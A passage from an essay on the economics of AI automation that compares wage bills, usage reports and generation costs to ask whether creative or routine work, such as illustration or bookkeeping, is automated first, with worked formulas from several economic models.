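The musicians' figure assumes that they all work full time year-round, but many do not. Even on that assumption, software developers cost employers about eleven times as much as graphic designers, writers and musicians combined. Office and administrative support makes up 11.4 percent of US employment, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Major occupational groups as a percentage of total employment, May 2025* (2026), and has a wage bill of about \$915 billion. Arts, design, entertainment, sports and media, a group that includes football coaches and public relations staff, makes up 1.3 percent and has a wage bill of about \$163 billion.

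These figures leave out the self-employed, who are common in the arts. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Craft and Fine Artists* lists 28,900 jobs for fine artists in 2025, well over twice the number on payrolls. The bureau's *Musicians and Singers* lists 169,800 jobs in 2024, 47 percent of them self-employed. But if all of these musicians worked full time at the mean hourly rate, their total pay would be about \$21 billion, less than a tenth of the developers', and much of it would be for live performance, which a music generator doesn't replace.

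Anthropic (2026), which makes the language model Claude, published some evidence in its June *Economic Index* report that conversations about better-paid work use more tokens. A supplier that charges by the token would tend to earn more from such work. Anthropic's researchers matched work conversations to the occupations that normally do the task. Marketing managers earn about twice as much as editors, and conversations about the managers' tasks used about 2.5 times as many tokens. The relationship is noisy, though. Pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, but conversations about pharmacists' tasks used only about a twentieth as many tokens.

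Wage bills are a good guide to what companies want to automate, and OpenAI's decision to close Sora and concentrate on coding is consistent with this. But they are poor evidence of what is technically easy. Software could produce a finished illustration before it could produce a full program, even though illustrators on payrolls together earn less than a billion dollars a year. Wage bills also don't put all clerical work ahead of art, since employers spend less on data entry keyers than on graphic designers. A company that has built a general-purpose model can sell it to illustrators' clients without a separate business case for illustration.

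### Artists before programmers?

The two views disagree most directly about programmers. When Appenzeller and colleagues made their prediction in 2022, programming assistants were still suggesting snippets. By autumn 2026, Anthropic's engineers were writing only a small part of the company's code themselves.

LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) reports that Claude now writes 90 percent of its own code, a figure Anthropic disclosed in the papers for its planned stock-market listing, which it made public in October 2026. 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site, adds from an amended filing that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of September's contributions to the codebase, and that in the third quarter each engineer contributed, on average, over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024.

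The share of code written by AI doesn't measure how many programmers it has displaced. Suppose AI writes exactly 90 percent of the code and each engineer contributes exactly 45 times as much as in 2024. For every 100 lines an engineer contributed then, an engineer now contributes 4,500, of which people write 450. People could therefore be writing more code than before, even though their share has fallen to a tenth. The true human share may be smaller, and lines of code are a crude measure of useful software, but the 90 percent figure still doesn't show how many engineers Anthropic needs.

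*Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (Huamani, 2026) reported that Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's model research and development in August, up from none in February. "Leading" meant completing most of a task from a high-level instruction, under human supervision. Staff did about 90 percent of the work in "collaboration" with Claude, which covers large pieces of work under close human direction.

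Anthropic is reporting on its own product, and few employers have staff who know the tools so well. Still, the prediction has held up poorly as a claim about capability. Appenzeller and colleagues described the products of 2022 accurately, but the automation of programming caught up within four years. This may be because models could be trained against tests, because companies had more to gain from coding than from pictures, or both. The rapid progress is consistent with either explanation and doesn't establish which mattered more. The original prediction was about replacing people, however, and these figures don't establish whether artists or programmers lost paid work first.

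### What people use the models for

If businesses automate checkable work first, they should use models mostly for code and office tasks. Figures from the September 2025 *Anthropic Economic Index report* point that way. The report compares people who typed into the chat site Claude.ai with businesses and developers whose own software called the model. Both groups used Claude heavily for coding, but businesses and developers used it more for that and for office tasks, while Claude.ai users did more writing and education. About 77 percent of the business uses followed an automation pattern, in which the customer hands over a task with little further input, compared with about 50 percent on Claude.ai.

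According to Anthropic's June 2026 figures, computer and mathematical occupations make up 3.4 percent of US employment but roughly 30 percent of Claude use. In Anthropic's first index, from early 2025, computing accounted for 37.2 percent of queries, and arts, design, sports, entertainment and media accounted for 10.3 percent, mostly for writing and editing. Computing's share of queries was about eleven times its share of employment, and the share for arts and media was about eight times. Most of the difference in use between the two fields therefore comes from computing having more jobs.

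The June report also sorted conversations by what Claude produced and whether the user wanted it for work. It covered ordinary chat and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, but not the programming tool Claude Code.

| What Claude produced | Share of conversations for work |
|---|---|
| Creative writing | 13% |
| Translation | 42% |
| Plans or strategies | 44% |
| Marketing content | 80% |
| Blogs or articles | 81% |
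| Database queries | 82% |

Fan fiction, worldbuilding and poetry dominated the personal creative writing. Generating fan fiction for fun probably doesn't replace paid work. But companies pay copywriters to produce marketing content and blogs, and people ask for these at work about as consistently as they ask for database queries. Documents and reports were the most common product of all work conversations, at 20 percent, and email drafts made up another 7 percent, so much of the writing people do with AI is office paperwork.

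People sometimes delegate creative writing without much supervision. The median Claude Code session that produced a blog post or article contained a single human prompt, compared with 13 rounds of back-and-forth for the median conversation in chat and Cowork. Some Claude Code users may have edited the text elsewhere, but they still handed over the whole draft without an automatic test to check it.

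OpenAI's *AI at Work* also found that writing was the leading workplace use of ChatGPT in every business function, including finance, sales and legal. In early 2026, OpenAI (2026) listed content creation among the fastest-growing tasks at work, alongside health-related documentation and information retrieval. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which runs to September 2026, shows that technical help and writing are more common in work messages than in personal ones. The dataset excludes business accounts and the coding agent Codex, so OpenAI warns that it probably understates business and technical use. Both companies' data exclude specialised image and music generators, so they are a poor guide to illustration and songwriting.

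People also use models for tasks that used to be part of someone else's job. Chin and Richmond (2026), in *Work at the Frontier*, classified work messages from ChatGPT users. Of the messages about tasks specific to an occupation, 43.5 percent concerned an occupation other than the user's own. Workers in many other occupations used ChatGPT for marketing and engineering tasks, so the pattern affects both copywriters and programmers. OpenAI's *How AI is expanding what people do at work* (2026) gives the examples of a small-business owner who drafts copy and a marketer who fixes a website without waiting for a developer.

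In each case, a specialist may have lost a job, or the work might otherwise never have been done. The messages don't show which, and as TechInformed's *OpenAI finds users venturing beyond their job roles with ChatGPT* points out, they don't even show whether anyone used the output. The same article describes a Google study that found Gemini activity in occupations covering more than 88 percent of US employment. In the median occupation, though, only 21 percent of the listed tasks reached Google's threshold for use.

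## The case that neither kind of work is automated as a whole

Machines take over tasks, and most jobs combine several. An illustrator agrees a brief, sketches, paints, makes changes and then chases the invoice, which is clerical work. A bookkeeper types in figures, but also rings a supplier to find out why two of them don't match. Both sides so far have assumed that a machine will take over all of illustration or bookkeeping, or none of it. If automation does proceed task by task, "creative" and "routine" work are the wrong categories to rank by which is automated first, and what happens to workers depends on which of their tasks a machine takes over.

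### Two kinds of clerk

*Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) compares two clerical jobs that computers transformed. Both were full of routine tasks in 1980, so Autor's 2003 model would have predicted similar outcomes for them.

| | Workers, 1980 | Workers, 2018 | Real hourly pay, 1980 | Real hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | \$13.07 | \$18.17 |
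| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | \$14.30 | \$12.43 |

Bookkeepers' pay rose by 39 percent while their number fell by 32 percent. Inventory clerks' pay fell by 13 percent and their number almost tripled. Autor and Thompson explain the difference in *Beyond Job Displacement*, an essay on the same research. Accounting software took over bookkeepers' filing and basic arithmetic, and left them with difficult reconciliations. Handheld scanners and stock systems took over tracking and pricing, the hardest parts of an inventory clerk's job, and left counting and shelving.

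Their explanation rests on two assumptions. A worker can do any task up to their level of expertise and none above it, and everyone in an occupation has to do all the tasks that machines don't. The hardest remaining task therefore determines who can do the job. If machines do that task, more people qualify and pay falls. If machines do the easy tasks, workers spend their time on work that few others can do, and pay rises.

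Autor and Thompson tested this on 303 occupations by comparing official task descriptions from 1977 and 2018. They scored each task's expertise by how rare and specialised its vocabulary was. When the expertise of an occupation's tasks rose by one standard deviation, pay rose by about 18 percent. A rise in expertise of a tenth of a standard deviation went with about 5 percent fewer jobs. Separately from changes in expertise, occupations that gained tasks tended to grow.

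The pattern is real but weak. On its own, the change in expertise accounts for about 4 percent of the differences in pay growth between occupations and 2 percent of the differences in employment growth. When Autor and Thompson used the routine tasks of 1977 to predict later changes, the effect on employment was close to zero until they dropped four occupations that had shrunk dramatically, including telephone operators. They also had to leave out typists and bank tellers, because their classifier had marked every task in those jobs as routine. They assume that some human tasks always remain, so their theory is least informative about the clerical jobs that a machine might take over entirely.

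### An illustrator whose first drafts are generated

Autor and Thompson's example of programmers also applies to illustrators, though they don't discuss them. Writing standard code is one of the easier parts of a senior engineer's job, so an AI that does it leaves more time for design. For a junior engineer, writing that code is the part of the job that takes the most expertise. Autor and Thompson expect beginners to earn less, but think their number may grow as people who know what they want to build enter the field without deep technical skills.

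Suppose a generator produces the first drafts for a magazine illustration. An established illustrator hired for ideas and judgment no longer has to do the easier part of the work and should earn more. A beginner who used to draw drafts from other people's ideas spent years learning a skill that the generator now replaces. People who can't draw but can choose and retouch a picture can now compete for the beginner's job.

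This holds only if the client still hires an illustrator for the rest of the work. In the earlier invented example, the designer did the remaining five minutes of work. ChatGPT users also often do tasks that belong to another occupation. An employer can't easily separate a bookkeeper's easy tasks from the hard ones, but a magazine that buys pictures one at a time can stop buying them. I therefore think the theory fits employed illustrators better than freelancers.

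Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, describes a model by the economists Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb that gives another reason why losing tasks can help a worker. They multiply the quality of a job's $n$ tasks together, so one bad task spoils the result. A worker with productivity $a$ divides working time $T$ equally between the tasks. If a machine does $k$ of them at quality $\theta$, the output is

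$$\theta^k\left(\frac{aT}{n-k}\right)^{n-k}.$$

Suppose a commission consists of a brief, a sketch, a painting and revisions, and output is the product of their qualities. An illustrator working alone does each at quality 1, so output is 1. A generator then takes over the sketch and the painting at quality 0.8, and the illustrator spends twice as long on the brief and the revisions, which doubles their quality. Output rises to $0.8^2 \times 2^2 = 2.56$, even though the generator draws worse than the illustrator did. The doubling is a generous assumption, since spending twice as long on a brief rarely makes it twice as good.

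In the same model, people whose jobs have few tasks are more likely to be replaced. In Imas's example, automating one task costs a firm \$10 million. If the worker has 19 other tasks, the firm still has to employ them, but if that task was the last one, the firm saves the whole wage. Imas worries most about truck drivers. By the same reasoning, data entry keyers are at risk, and so are illustrators who only upload stock pictures and never speak to a client.

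### More competitors for the same work

In their 2023 reappraisal, Frey and Osborne thought that generative models could now automate creative tasks that recombine existing ideas. In their view, a model might write another Batman plot, which would be dull without human help, but it could not write *The Seventh Seal*. They still thought it was a mistake to see these models as automation technology, because a person had to write the prompt, choose from the results and usually edit them. That argument is now much weaker for text, because people have coding agents write whole blog posts from a single prompt.

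Frey and Osborne expected average writers and designers to undercut more skilled ones, without widespread job losses. This prediction about pay doesn't depend on the editing. They compared generative AI to Uber. Once drivers had satellite navigation, knowing every street in New York was no longer a valuable skill, and many more people could drive passengers for a living. In Autor and Thompson's terms, satellite navigation removed the expert task. Research by Frey and colleagues found that drivers' hourly earnings fell by about 10 percent when Uber entered a city.

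But easier entry into an occupation may only be a stage before automation. When electric street lamps replaced gas, each had its own switch, and lighting them became so easy that children did it on the way to school. Then engineers controlled the lamps from substations, and cities hardly needed lamplighters. Frey and Osborne did not expect a similar step soon with generative AI, partly because of a shortage of training data. In programming, AI developers have since avoided that shortage by training models against tests.

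They also expected some occupations to disappear outright, including telemarketers, call-centre operators and copy editors. Even on their account, then, some creative and some routine jobs are automated entirely. They thought long-standing relationships would protect people better than creativity alone, and noted that Amazon gave large suppliers such as Nestlé a human account manager and used AI to negotiate smaller contracts.

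### Three questions about a job

OpenAI published a framework in April 2026 that sorts 921 occupations, covering about 148 million US jobs. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) lists three questions:

- Can AI do a meaningful share of the tasks?
- Is a person still central to delivering the work, supervising it or taking responsibility for it?
- If AI makes the service cheaper, will demand grow enough to absorb the gain in productivity?

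| Expected outcome | Share of jobs | OpenAI's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Higher automation risk | 18% | Data-entry clerks, proofreaders, some bookkeeping roles |
| Reorganisation | 24% | Accountants, lawyers, software developers |
| Growth with AI | 12% | Tutors, mental-health counsellors, financial advisers |
| Less immediate change | 46% | Electricians, plumbers, roofers |

*The AI jobs transition framework* (Richmond, 2026) divides office work by who is accountable for it. A bookkeeper may be at risk while an accountant keeps the same title but does different work. Richmond stresses in the full report that the categories are not forecasts of job losses.

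Neither publication assigns illustrators, designers or musicians to a category. Richmond ranks graphic designers among the occupations where demand responds most to a lower price, and places editors in the middle. The designers' ranking suggests growth, but the same high group includes software developers, whom OpenAI lists among the jobs that will reorganise. The ranking is also fragile because Richmond got the estimates by asking a GPT-5.4 model how much more people would buy if the price fell by 10 percent, under rules that tend to give entertainment and marketing higher figures than health care.

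Richmond checked the categories against ChatGPT use in late 2025. On a usage index from 0 to 100, the jobs at highest risk scored 23.8, those expected to grow scored 22.7, and those with less immediate change scored 6.4. Use was therefore much higher in jobs that AI can help with, but differed little between those at highest risk and those expected to grow. Unemployment doesn't yet distinguish those two groups either. Between early 2024 and early 2026, it rose by 0.3 percentage points in each of the three groups that AI affects most, and by 0.6 points in the group with less immediate change.

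### When cheaper work means more work

OpenAI's third question has a simple mathematical form. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, assumes that competition keeps the price of a product equal to the cost of the labour in it. If the human labour per piece falls to a fraction $h$ of its old level, the price falls to $h$ as well. Customers then buy $h^{-e}$ times as many pieces, where $e$ is the price elasticity of demand, a measure of how strongly they respond to price. Total labour changes by

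$$h \times h^{-e} = h^{1-e}.$$

Suppose a generator halves the time an illustrator needs for a picture, so $h = 0.5$. If $e = 0.5$, customers buy 1.41 times as many pictures, and total labour falls to 0.71 of its old level. If $e = 1.5$, they buy 2.83 times as many, and labour rises to 1.41 times its old level. If $e = 1$, total labour stays the same.

This works only if the whole saving reaches the customer, with none kept by the illustrator's agent or the software company. It also assumes that wages, incomes and quality stay the same, and that the extra pictures need as much human labour as the others. The least realistic assumption is that the elasticity stays constant however far the price falls. For the 48-fold fall in the earlier invented example, the formula with $e = 1.5$ gives almost sevenfold growth in illustrators' work, but only because customers would want 333 times as many pictures.

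Bessen's history of cotton shows why elasticity tends to fall. In the nineteenth century, output per American textile worker rose nearly thirtyfold, but people bought a hundred times as much cloth, so the labour needed to make it more than tripled. Families that could barely afford one set of clothes bought a second, and later bought curtains. Eventually people had most of the cloth they wanted, and further price cuts increased sales only a little. US mills weaving cotton and synthetic cloth employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011, a fall Bessen attributes partly to trade.

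Nobody has good measurements of where pictures, songs and articles are on this curve. Frey and Osborne thought entertainment was already near the end of it. They argued that people wouldn't watch much more Netflix if it were cheaper and better, because their time is limited. This is persuasive for films and songs, but less so for pictures on small shops' websites, because many of the shops that might buy a picture have never bought one.

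The argument fails completely when $h$ reaches zero. With $e = 1.5$, the formula predicts that labour grows without limit as $h$ shrinks, because the price falls to zero and sales become infinite. But computation costs something, so the price stays above zero and sales stay finite, and a finite number of pictures that each take zero hours requires no labour. If computation costs 1 percent of the old price, total labour is $h(h+0.01)^{-1.5}$, which rises to 3.8 times its old level when $h$ is 0.02 but is back below the old level by the time $h$ is 0.001. A growing occupation can therefore be close to disappearing. Bessen excludes complete replacement from the model because it has been rare, although it did happen to lamplighters.

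### Splits within occupations

If automation takes over individual tasks rather than whole occupations, its effects should vary at least as much within illustration or bookkeeping as between them. Neither of the other two views predicts this. Within each field, cheap, one-off jobs such as small freelance contracts should disappear before expensive commissions from regular clients, and beginners should do worse than established workers. In-person work, including arts jobs, should hold up or grow even where the recorded or printed version becomes nearly free.

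Anyone can make this view fit any result by deciding afterwards which tasks were expert. Autor and Thompson's scores avoid that problem, but they may suit creative work badly. Their measure rates "luminance" as a sign of much more expertise than "color", which is almost a thousand times more common. Official descriptions of an illustrator's work use mostly ordinary words, so the scores may understate the expertise it requires.

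The clearest test is what happens to the pay and numbers of junior illustrators and copywriters. If generative models have only made the work easier to enter, their pay should fall and their numbers should rise. If both fall, clients either want little additional work at the lower price or no longer need beginners to produce it.

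## What a generated image, song or text costs against a human one

The cost comparisons so far have used invented prices or the investors' figures from 2022 and 2023. Suppliers now publish their prices, so estimating the computing cost no longer requires guesswork, but the human cost still depends on assumptions about how long a piece of work takes.

### What suppliers charge

The table uses Google's prices for its Gemini 3 family and related models, and the text prices in OpenAI's *Flagship models*.

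| Product | Model | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Image | Imagen 4 Fast (Google) | 2 cents |
| Image, 4K resolution | Gemini 3 Pro Image (Google) | 24 cents |
| Full song | Lyria 3 Pro (Google) | 8 cents |
| 1,000 words | GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.3 cents |
| 1,000 words | GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 5.3 cents |
| Minute of video, 720p | Veo 3.1 Lite (Google) | \$3 |
| Minute of video, 4K | Veo 3.1 Standard (Google) | \$36 |

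OpenAI charges \$10 per million output tokens for Sol and \$40 for Astra, and 1,000 English words take about 1,333 tokens. The text prices leave out reasoning tokens, which a model writes to work through a task before it answers. Customers pay for these at the same rate. If Astra writes 10,000 reasoning tokens before a 1,000-word article, the article costs about 45 cents instead of 5.

OpenAI charges \$30 per million tokens for pictures, and its price calculator gives an example of 823 tokens, or about 2.5 cents. The calculations below use that price. It is 25 times the tenth of a cent that Appenzeller and colleagues gave for computation in 2022, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the models are different and a list price has to cover more than the chips' running time.

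### How fast the price falls

The research group Epoch AI estimates that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year (Roodman and Bye, 2026, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*). In January 2025, answering PhD-level science questions with 75 percent accuracy cost 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents.

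The price falls fastest just after a model first reaches a score, by 75-fold a year, and the decline slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new capability before competitors catch up. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found a slower decline of 5- to 10-fold a year. It also found that the cost of running the most advanced models was rising 3- to 18-fold a year, so a customer who always buys the best model may save nothing.

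Neither study measured pictures or songs, and list prices for images have not fallen anywhere near 13-fold a year. OpenAI priced a square image from gpt-image-1, which it has since shut down, at roughly 2, 7 or 19 cents depending on quality. Google's prices today span about the same range. Newer models can do more for the money, so a picture of fixed quality may well have become cheaper, but these prices aren't enough to work out by how much.

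A reader called Mira raised a more important objection in a comment on Roodman and Bye's article. Benchmark prices leave out the cost of retries, checking and having a person approve the work before anyone uses it. Mira expected the full price of open-ended work to fall much more slowly than 13-fold a year.

### The cost of an accepted deliverable

An accepted deliverable is a finished piece of work that a paying client would take without further changes. Adding a term for revision to the earlier formula for retries gives its average cost:

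$$\frac{c+v}{p} + r$$

As before, $c$ is the cost of generating an attempt, $v$ is the cost of inspecting it, and $p$ is the chance that it is good enough. The new term, $r$, is the cost of any work a person does afterwards on the chosen attempt.

A viewer can reject a picture in five seconds, but hearing a three-minute song takes three minutes and reading 1,000 words takes about four. If the reviewer's time costs \$30 an hour, one inspection costs 4 cents for the picture, \$1.50 for the song and \$2 for the text. Inspecting the song or the text costs far more than the computation used to generate it.

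The next table assumes that a user needs 12 attempts to get a usable picture, 10 for a song and 3 for an article, and doesn't revise the results. Text costs are for the more expensive of the two text models. The human prices assume 4 hours of work for an illustrator, 10 for a musician and 3 for a writer, at the average US pay given earlier for each occupation.

| | Picture | Song | 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
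| Human price | \$141 | \$605 | \$124 |
| Computation, all attempts | \$0.30 | \$0.80 | \$0.16 |
| Inspection, all attempts | \$0.50 | \$15.00 | \$6.00 |
| Human price ÷ computation | 470 | 760 | 780 |
| Human price ÷ (computation + inspection) | 180 | 38 | 20 |

Counting only computation, the machine's cost advantage is largest for the article and smallest for the picture. Adding the cost of inspecting the output reverses that ranking. The hours and numbers of attempts are guesses. If a listener gives up on each bad song after 20 seconds, for example, listening costs about \$3 instead of \$15, and the song's ratio rises to about 160. Small changes in these guesses don't alter the ranking, though, because people can take in a picture much faster than a song or an article.

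Video, unlike text, costs more to generate than to inspect. Generating a one-minute clip costs \$3 to \$36, and watching it costs 50 cents. Ten attempts at a usable minute therefore cost \$30 to \$360 in computation and \$5 in inspection. A fall in computing prices would reduce the cost of video much more than the cost of text.

### The 2022 image again

The investors' comparison leaves out the cost of a person choosing among the generated pictures. At their 2022 price, a dozen attempts cost \$0.012. A minute spent choosing one, at \$30 an hour, adds \$0.50, so the picture costs about \$0.51. The human prices in the investors' essays, \$10 and \$100, are about 20 and 200 times that, not the 10,000 to 100,000 times the investors claimed.

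Cheaper computation would hardly increase the saving. Even if the dozen images were free, the picture would still cost \$0.50 and the saving would be 20 to 200 times. At today's 2.5 cents an image, the picture costs \$0.80 and the saving is about 13 to 125 times. At Google's top price of 24 cents, the saving is only 3 to 30 times, although a buyer of the best model may need fewer than a dozen attempts.

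Revision matters more than any of this. OpenAI warns that its image models can still have trouble placing text precisely, keeping a recurring character or brand element consistent, and positioning objects in a structured layout. If a designer on \$30 an hour spends 15 minutes fixing these faults, $r$ is \$7.50 and the generated picture costs \$8.30. A \$100 human picture then costs only about 12 times as much, and a \$10 one costs only \$1.70 more. A shop can skip the repairs if it just wants a cheerful picture for a newsletter, but it often needs them if the picture has to show its own logo on a mug.

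A 20-fold saving is still enormous by the standards of office software, so the correction doesn't help illustrators who sell single pictures. But it removes the investors' main reason for treating pictures as a special case. In the earlier hypothetical example, software made invoice entry about three times cheaper, and a few minutes of revision can erase the difference between a threefold saving and a 20-fold one.

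### A whole commission

Most paid creative work involves more than a single picture. The Remote Labor Index, a test built from real freelance projects, gives a rough price for larger projects. They include design, video, architecture and data analysis, and cost about \$600 on average when professionals did them. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that human judges accepted 15.8 percent of the projects that Anthropic's model Fable 5 attempted. The testers let the model spend up to \$150 on each.

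If every attempt had reached that cap, an accepted project would have cost

$$\frac{\$150}{0.158} \approx \$950$$

before anyone was paid to inspect it. That is about 60 percent more than the professional charged.

This figure is an upper bound on what the testers spent per accepted project. The true figure is probably well below it, because they set the cap so that most projects would finish without reaching it. If the average attempt cost \$75, an accepted project would cost about \$475. Falling prices would lower the cost further, and a client who gave the model only the kinds of work it usually does well would pay for fewer failures. The calculation also counts rejected work as worthless, though some of it may save a professional time.

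The formula can also mislead here, because 15.8 percent is the share of projects that succeeded, not the chance of success on each attempt at the same project. The model may fail at a difficult commission every time, so a client who tries six or seven times may still have to hire a professional.

Suppose a client lets the model try every project first and pays a professional \$600 for each one it fails. The attempt saves \$600 in 15.8 percent of cases, so it is worth making only if computation and inspection together cost less than

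$$0.158 \times \$600 \approx \$95.$$

The client loses money at the full \$150, but gains about \$20 per project if computation costs \$60 and inspection takes half an hour. This assumes that the projects the model can do are as expensive as the rest. If they are mostly the cheaper ones, the client gains less.

The cost of inspection also affects which model to buy. Opus 4.8, another Anthropic model, had a cap of \$50 and succeeded on 8.3 percent of projects, so its computation costs at most about \$600 per accepted project. It looks cheaper than Fable 5 on computation alone, but its users inspect about twelve projects per accepted project, compared with about six for Fable 5. If each inspection costs more than about \$62, Fable 5 is cheaper overall, assuming that both reach their spending caps.

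Clients can't easily give the inspection to another AI model either. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that accepted two to three times as much of the newer models' work as people did. Inspecting a 3D model or video project properly means opening it in professional software and looking for faults, which can take much longer than glancing at a picture.

Generating a single picture is already many times cheaper than commissioning one, even after paying someone to choose it. Whether generation is cheaper for a whole project depends more on how often it fails than on the price of computing.

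### When computing power is scarce

A machine has an absolute advantage in a task if it does the task more cheaply than a person. By the figures above, machines have this advantage for both single pictures and invoices. If firms could buy unlimited computing power at today's prices, they would gain from automating both at once, even though one saving is much larger than the other.

Tasks are automated in a particular order only when computing power is scarce, which it is. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, although the capacity available for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. A firm that can't get all the computing power it wants should use it where each dollar spent on it saves the most in human labor costs. Even if a machine is better than people at everything, using it for one task means not using it for another, which economists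 explain with the principle of comparative advantage.

If $H$ is the human price, the saving per dollar of computation is

$$\frac{H - v/p - r}{c/p}.$$

| Work | Human cost saved | Computation | Saved per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture that would cost \$100 | \$99.50 | \$0.30 | 330 |
| Invoice entry (invented figures) | \$0.67 | \$0.01 | 67 |
| Picture that would cost \$10 | \$9.50 | \$0.30 | 32 |
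| Remote Labor Index project, at the cap | \$95 before inspection | \$150 | 0.6 |

Ranked by scarcity, custom pictures come first, as the investors would expect. Invoices come next, then cheap stock pictures, with whole commissions a long way behind.

But pictures use so little computation that generating them first hardly delays other work. Suppose a company can get \$30 of computation a day, and needs ten \$100 pictures and 10,000 invoice entries. The pictures use \$3 of computation and save \$995. The other \$27 pays for 2,700 entries, compared with 3,000 if the company generated no pictures. Automating all its illustration therefore delays 300 of the 10,000 entries, or 3 percent.

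US employers have about 209,000 fine artists and graphic designers. If each produced a finished picture every working hour, replacing every picture with a dozen generated attempts at 2.5 cents each would cost about \$130 million a year. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic, which doesn't specialise in pictures, spends close to \$40 billion a year on computing and infrastructure. The generated pictures would cost about a third of one percent of that.

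Unlike the other creative products, video competes with other uses for chips, because a minute of it costs at least as much to generate as hundreds of pictures. This fits OpenAI's decision to close Sora and use the computing power for coding, which would make little sense for a product that made only still images. If scarcity raised chip prices tenfold, a \$100 picture would still cost only \$3.50 to generate and choose, but a usable minute of video could cost thousands of dollars.

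### What economic models imply about the order

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, follows the logic of scarce computation to its end. Restrepo, an economist at Yale, assumes that machines will eventually be able to do all work if they use enough computation, and that the supply of it will keep growing. The amount done of any type of work $\omega$ is

$$X(\omega) = L(\omega) + \frac{Q(\omega)}{\alpha(\omega)},$$

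where $L$ is human labour, $Q$ is computation, and $\alpha$ is the computation needed to replace one unit of labour. Anything a person does saves $\alpha$ units of computation for use elsewhere, so employers will pay no more than those units are worth.

If \$0.30 of computation replaces a picture that takes an illustrator four hours to draw, this limit means the illustrator can earn no more than about 7 cents an hour by drawing it. In Restrepo's model, workers can move to whatever work within their skills is hardest for machines to replace, and Restrepo expects average wages to end up higher than before. But the illustrator can do this only with another skill that takes more computation to replace.

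Restrepo separates bottleneck work, such as producing energy and food, from supplementary work, without which the economy can still grow. Machines eventually do all the bottleneck work, but people may keep some of the supplementary work, which Restrepo suggests might include literature, design, arts and crafts, and customer support. Because that list mixes creative and routine jobs, it doesn't support either answer to the question of which is automated first. It also describes the distant future, because the model takes as given when machines become able to do each task.

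In this model, people keep supplementary work only where it pays too little to justify using computation instead. Writing a novel might stay human if it needed a vast amount of computation, but making a picture that needs 30 cents of computation would not. Restrepo also rejects the idea that comparative advantage always leaves people some kind of work to specialize in. A large enough trading partner produces both goods and sets their prices, and Restrepo expects computation to become that partner.

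The economists Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs instead study ranks within a firm. As Wong notes in *The Skill Content of AI* (2026), they place AI in a knowledge hierarchy and distinguish autonomous agents from copilots. In such a hierarchy, less knowledgeable workers do the ordinary work and pass difficult problems to experts. An autonomous AI with a beginner's knowledge moves people from ordinary work to problem-solving, while one with an expert's knowledge does the reverse.

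This implies that the order of automation depends more on a worker's rank than on their field. An AI that matches a junior employee would take over routine drawing and routine bookkeeping at about the same time, if it knew as much about both. The distinction between agents and copilots corresponds to the inspection cost in the formula above. An image generator is closer to a copilot when a person must approve every picture, even if it draws the whole picture.

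Wong's own model gives the most definite order. Every task uses some mix of "distributional" skill, which a machine can learn from recorded text and images, and "first-personal" skill, which comes from living through situations. Wong, an economist at the University of Hong Kong, assumes that AI has none of the second kind, because no record contains the experience itself. The output of a task is

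$$q = \left[\alpha_D\, s_D^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma} + \alpha_H\, s_H^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}\right]^{\sigma/(\sigma-1)},$$

where $s_D$ and $s_H$ are the worker's distributional and first-personal skill, the two weights $\alpha_D$ and $\alpha_H$ add up to 1, and $\sigma$ measures how easily one skill makes up for lack of the other.

For AI, $s_H$ is zero. If the two skills are substitutes ($\sigma > 1$), AI can still produce something. For example, with $\alpha_D = 0.8$ and $\sigma = 2$, its output is 64 percent of its distributional skill. If the skills are complements ($\sigma < 1$) and the task needs both, its output is zero however cheap computation gets. AI therefore first takes over tasks that need only recorded knowledge, then mixed tasks where that knowledge can replace experience, but never tasks where it cannot.

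By that rule, stock illustration and data entry should both be automated early, and a designer who plans a room with a client should keep the job. Wong's opening example is IKEA, whose chatbot was resolving about 47 percent of customer enquiries within two years of its launch in 2021. IKEA retrained 8,500 call-centre workers as remote interior design consultants, and the new service brought in about €1.3 billion. IKEA thus automated routine work and moved people into creative work, the reverse of Altman's order, although Wong thinks the consultants' conversation with the client protects them, rather than the design itself.

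The weak point of Wong's argument is how heavily it depends on $\sigma$. Wong scores occupations by how much they depend on dealing with people, and customer service representatives score high, as do nurses and teachers. Yet IKEA's chatbot took over nearly half of its representatives' enquiries. Wong argues that a correct answer makes empathy unnecessary, so the two skills are substitutes in that job. This is reasonable, but it means the score cannot predict which jobs machines will take first unless someone also measures $\sigma$.

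The assumption that AI has no first-personal skill at all is also doubtful for art. Models learn from novels, songs and people's ratings of pictures, which record how experience feels and how audiences respond. These records may be poor substitutes for lived experience, but a buyer who chooses a picture from a catalogue judges only the picture.

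## How close generated work comes to professional work

The cost of an accepted picture or song depends on the chance that an attempt is good enough, and researchers have measured that chance in two ways. In a blind comparison, people judge one finished piece, such as a page of prose, without knowing whether a person or a machine made it. In a test of commissioned work, a model receives a brief and must deliver everything the client requested. Generated work often wins blind comparisons, but the best model on the main test of commissioned work failed more than four in five projects.

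### A page of prose

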